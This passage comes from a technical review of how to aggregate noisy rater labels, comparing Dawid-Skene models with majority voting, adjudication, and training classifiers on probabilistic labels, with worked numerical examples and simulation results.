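The largest gain was on data from the online game Phrase Detectives. Some players admitted to answering carelessly, and they almost always chose the most common category. Voting counts those answers in full, while the Dawid-Skene model gives them almost no weight because they carry no information about the item. The difference is clearest in the rarer categories. Averaged over the four categories, voting recovered 63% of the phrases that belonged to each, and the Dawid-Skene model recovered 87%.

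### When voting is already the best rule

For yes-or-no questions, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, worked out exactly when no method can improve on a majority vote. Suppose that every rater has the same error rate $e$ for both classes, that $e$ is below one half, and that errors are independent. With an odd number of raters, voting gives the best possible answer on every item if and only if the prevalence $\pi$ satisfies

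$$e < \pi < 1 - e.$$

If raters are 80% accurate, voting is therefore optimal for any prevalence between 20% and 80%. This range doesn't depend on the number of raters, because the closest possible vote always has a margin of one. At 80% accuracy, that one extra vote multiplies the odds by four, which is enough to decide the label unless one class is more than four times as common as the other.

Suppose only 10% of items are positive and three such raters label each one. When two say yes and one says no, the item has a 31% chance of being positive, so the majority is probably wrong. Voting gets 89.6% of all items right, while calling an item positive only when all three raters say yes gets 94.4% right. However, the stricter rule finds just 51% of the positive items, compared with 90% for voting, so a hospital looking for missed cancers might prefer voting.

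Voting also fails when one kind of error is much more common than the other. Suppose five raters each have 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and half the items are positive. If two say yes and three say no, the majority vote is negative, but the probability that the item is positive is 91%, because these raters often miss positives and seldom raise false alarms.

Purificato and colleagues compare voting with an ideal rule that knows the prevalence and error rates. A real model has to estimate them, so voting can also outperform it somewhat outside the range where voting is optimal. They show how to check the condition using estimated error rates, with a safety margin for mistakes in the estimates.

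### Simulations in which raters differ

In a simulation, researchers know the true labels and can vary one feature of the raters at a time. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated three, five or seven votes per item from raters of varying accuracy, including some who were usually wrong. Over 60 runs, the Dawid-Skene model recovered 6 to 7 percentage points more of the true labels than majority voting. Without the raters who were usually wrong, its lead fell to 3.0 to 3.5 points. When raters missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, the lead grew to 8.7 to 10.8 points.

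The paper also tested a common compromise, a vote weighted by how often each rater agrees with the majority. With three votes per item, this gave the same accuracy as an ordinary vote. Even the bad raters kept almost full weight, because each rater's own vote was one of the three that decided the majority, and that majority was wrong on a fifth of the items.

Experts who rate countries on a scale differ in their standards as well as their skill. Marquardt and Pemstein (2017), in *IRT models for expert-coded panel data*, tested whether models like V-Dem's improve on a simple average of the ratings. They treated the average of the real ratings of freedom from political killings for each country and year as the true level, then simulated new ratings from those levels. Each simulated expert rated the same countries and years as a real one, so the simulated data had as few links between countries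 as the real data.

The researchers combined three degrees of variation in reliability with seven patterns of differences in standards, for 21 conditions in all, and simulated each condition three times. In the worst case for reliability, about 18% of the experts used the scale backwards. The results depended mainly on how much the experts differed:

- When experts were equally reliable or varied moderately, and their standards were similar, most models were about as accurate as the average.
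- When reliability varied greatly, models that estimated it for each expert did clearly better than the average.
- When some experts were much stricter than others across the whole scale, a model that moved all of an expert's thresholds by one amount did better than a model with separate thresholds, which is the kind V-Dem uses.

These simulations favour the models because they generated ratings in much the same way as the models assume. Marquardt and Pemstein (2023), in *Estimating latent traits from expert surveys*, therefore also simulated experts who stretch and shift the scale instead of applying thresholds. Hierarchical models again matched the average when experts made small errors and beat it when they made large ones. Models without partial pooling did worse than hierarchical ones because each expert supplies too little information.

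On the real ratings of political killings, the models' estimates correlated highly with the simple averages. The clearest difference was that the 95% intervals around the averages often covered the whole rating scale, while the models' intervals were much narrower. Narrow intervals are useful only if they contain the truth as often as they should, which can't be checked using the real ratings.

### When modelling does worse than voting

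A model needs enough labels from each rater to estimate that rater's errors. One of the datasets that Li and colleagues used has five categories and 461 raters, who gave an average of 3.7 labels each. A confusion matrix for five categories has 20 free probabilities, so almost all of each rater's matrix has to come from a prior. A model with one number per rater, or a plain vote, is a safer choice for data like these.

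This waste is worse on ordered scales, because the Dawid-Skene model ignores the order of the categories. On a five-point scale, it estimates 20 probabilities per judge. *AGORA* (2026) presents a method for combining ratings from language models that judge quality on a scale, and one version of it estimates five numbers instead. The paper also proves that if quality varies continuously, the Dawid-Skene model stays below the best achievable accuracy however many items it is given.

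Shared mistakes can reduce accuracy more than a shortage of labels does. Suppose that half the items are positive and five raters are each right on 80% of items. Two of the raters always give the same label, as two versions of one language model might, and the other three make independent errors. A majority vote is right on 89.6% of items. The Dawid-Skene model is right on only 80%, because it estimates that the matching pair never make errors, as in the earlier example with three raters, and so always outputs their label.

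Voting is worth considering when the raters are language models, because it doesn't give them extra weight for agreeing with each other. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) recommends a simple majority vote of eleven language models, partly because it is easy to understand and needs no training data. It also cites Paun and colleagues as evidence that voting outperforms more complex models when a moderate number of fairly good raters label each item. But in Paun and colleagues' results, the Dawid-Skene model beat voting on two datasets and tied on the other two. Voting also doesn't protect against shared mistakes, since six language models that make the same error outvote the other five.

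### Cheap labels, trained raters and adjudicators

Passonneau and Carpenter compared two ways of labelling which meaning a word has in a sentence. Trained college students labelled about 1,000 sentences for each word, usually with one student per sentence. For 45 of the words, 228 online workers then supplied up to 25 labels per sentence, which the researchers combined using the Dawid-Skene model. Payments totalled about \$0.70 per sentence for the students and \$0.33 for the online workers.

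The saving came from the workers' low pay, since a majority vote on the same labels would have cost just as much. The study also had no independent record of the true meanings. As evidence for the quality of the modelled labels, Passonneau and Carpenter estimated that a label from an online worker was as informative as one from a trained student. They also reported that for 42 of the 45 words, the model gave one meaning a probability above 99% in at least 80% of sentences. These high probabilities are weak evidence because, with 20 or more labels per sentence, a model that assumes independent errors will give one meaning a probability close to 100% even when opinion is divided, as it was in the example of the joke.

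None of these studies compares a model with expert adjudication on items whose true class is known, but a simple calculation shows how much adjudication could help. Suppose three raters are each 80% accurate, independently of one another, on a yes-or-no question, and half the items are positive. They disagree on 48% of items. A majority vote is right on 89.6% of all items, and no model can do better with those labels. If an adjudicator who is right 95% of the time settles every disagreement, accuracy rises to 96.8%.

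Adding more ordinary raters could achieve almost the same result. A vote among seven raters would be right on 96.7% of items but would need four more labels per item. The adjudicator reads 48% of the items, so adjudication is cheaper if an adjudicator's decision costs less than about eight ordinary labels. In the study of word meanings, a trained student's label cost roughly 40 times as much as an online worker's.

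The calculation assumes independent errors, so it overstates the larger panel's accuracy if its members trained together. It may also overstate the adjudicator's accuracy, because disputed items are often the hardest. A model can help direct an adjudicator's time by identifying the items with the most uncertain labels. Paun and colleagues found that setting those items aside raised accuracy on the rest for every model they tested.

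### Training a classifier on probabilities

A model of raters gives each item a probability, but many developers replace it with the most likely class before training a classifier. Carpenter (2023), in *Training a classifier with a probabilistic data set*, simulated what this loses. Each of 32 runs had 1,024 training items with 32 features, and a logistic regression with known weights determined the probability that each item was positive. Carpenter then tried to recover the weights in several ways:

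| What the classifier learns from | Squared error in the weights | Typical probability given to the actual class of a new item |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of each probability | 1.2 | 78% |
| Both classes, weighted by probability | 2.2 | 78% |
| A class drawn at random using the probability | 4.9 | 77% |
| The most likely class | 15.1 | 75% |

The first method fits a linear regression to the log-odds, which works well because logistic regression assumes that log-odds change linearly with the features. Among the methods that train an ordinary logistic regression, weighting did best, random sampling came next, and choosing the most likely class did much worse. The methods differed much less in their predictions than in their coefficients, so the choice of method matters more to someone who wants to know how strongly a feature is related to a disease than to someone who only wants predictions.

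Choosing the most likely class loses information because it gives an item with a 51% probability the same label as one with a 99% probability. If 100 X-rays show the same faint shadow and each has a 60% probability of being positive, choosing the most likely class labels all 100 positive, so the classifier learns that the shadow is a sure sign of disease. Drawing each X-ray's class at random according to its probability makes about 60 positive, which is right on average, but the number could be 50 or 70. Weighting instead counts each X-ray as 0.6 of a positive and 0.4 of a negative, so the total is always 60. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same ranking. They add that the probabilities stop the classifier from making overly extreme predictions.

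Carpenter supplied the exact probability given each item's features, which nobody has in practice. Adding random noise to the log-odds raised the error only from 1.2 to 1.5, but probabilities from a model of raters can also be systematically wrong. For example, suppose half of all items are positive and one rater with 80% accuracy labels each item. A Dawid-Skene model that is given this accuracy but doesn't use the features assigns a 0.8 probability of being positive to every item labelled yes and 0.2 to every item labelled no.

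If the features of a group of items show that they are certainly positive, the rater still says yes to only 80% of them, so their average probability is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Choosing the most likely class would give an average of 0.80, which is closer to the correct value of 1, so the ranking in Carpenter's table may not hold here. Estimating the classifier and the raters' errors together, as Raykar and colleagues did, solves this problem. The probabilities then take the features into account and are right on average if the model is correct.

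Regression on log-odds can also confuse the number of raters with the features of the item. If ten independent raters with 80% accuracy all say yes, the odds are about a million to one. The odds are that high because ten raters happened to read the item, but a regression would attribute them to the item's features.

### Scoring methods against the labels in question

Many of these comparisons are partly circular because they test whether a model can improve on expert judgment by scoring it against expert judgment. If a method corrects a mistake in the reference labels, the correction counts as an error.

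In the study of word meanings, the choice of answer key determines whether voting or the model looks more accurate. The students' labels matched the online workers' most common label more often than they matched the model's answer, so voting would have beaten the model if the students had been the reference standard. Passonneau and Carpenter trust the model more than the students, so they treat the mismatches between the two as the students' errors. For some words, neither side may have been wrong. In 19% of the sentences with the verb "meet", the student chose the sense of filling a need, while the workers' most common choice was satisfying a condition. The next version of the dictionary dropped the workers' sense, which suggests that the distinction was too fine to have a clear answer.

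Paun and colleagues' other test was to predict hidden labels, which needs no reference standard. But a model scores well on this test by predicting what raters will say, even when they are wrong. If two raters share a misconception, a model that learns to predict the resulting errors will score better.

Simulation avoids the circularity because the researcher sets the true values before generating any labels, but its weakness is that the researcher also chooses how raters err. In the simulation of retail products, every vote was independent given the true label, so the result can't show how the Dawid-Skene model would perform if raters tended to make the same mistakes. Simulations are most informative when they deliberately violate the model's assumptions, as Marquardt and Pemstein's second study did.

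Later outcomes and independent measurements reveal the truth independently of the raters, provided that every item, or a random sample, is checked. Models have looked worse on such evidence than in simulations, as with Raykar and colleagues' biopsied breast lesions and Pepe and Janes's hearing tests.

Researchers can also plant items with known answers among the ordinary ones, such as X-rays from patients whose diagnosis was later confirmed by surgery. Raters must not be able to recognise these items, and the items should be as difficult as the rest. If they are all textbook cases, every method will score close to 100% and researchers will learn nothing about how the methods perform on borderline X-rays.

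Far fewer items may need verification if the only goal is to find out which of two methods is more accurate. When voting and a model choose the same class for an item, they are both right or both wrong, so that item doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. If the methods differ on 500 of 10,000 items, verifying a random 200 of those 500 gives an unbiased estimate of the difference. Checking only disagreements does not show how accurate either method is overall.
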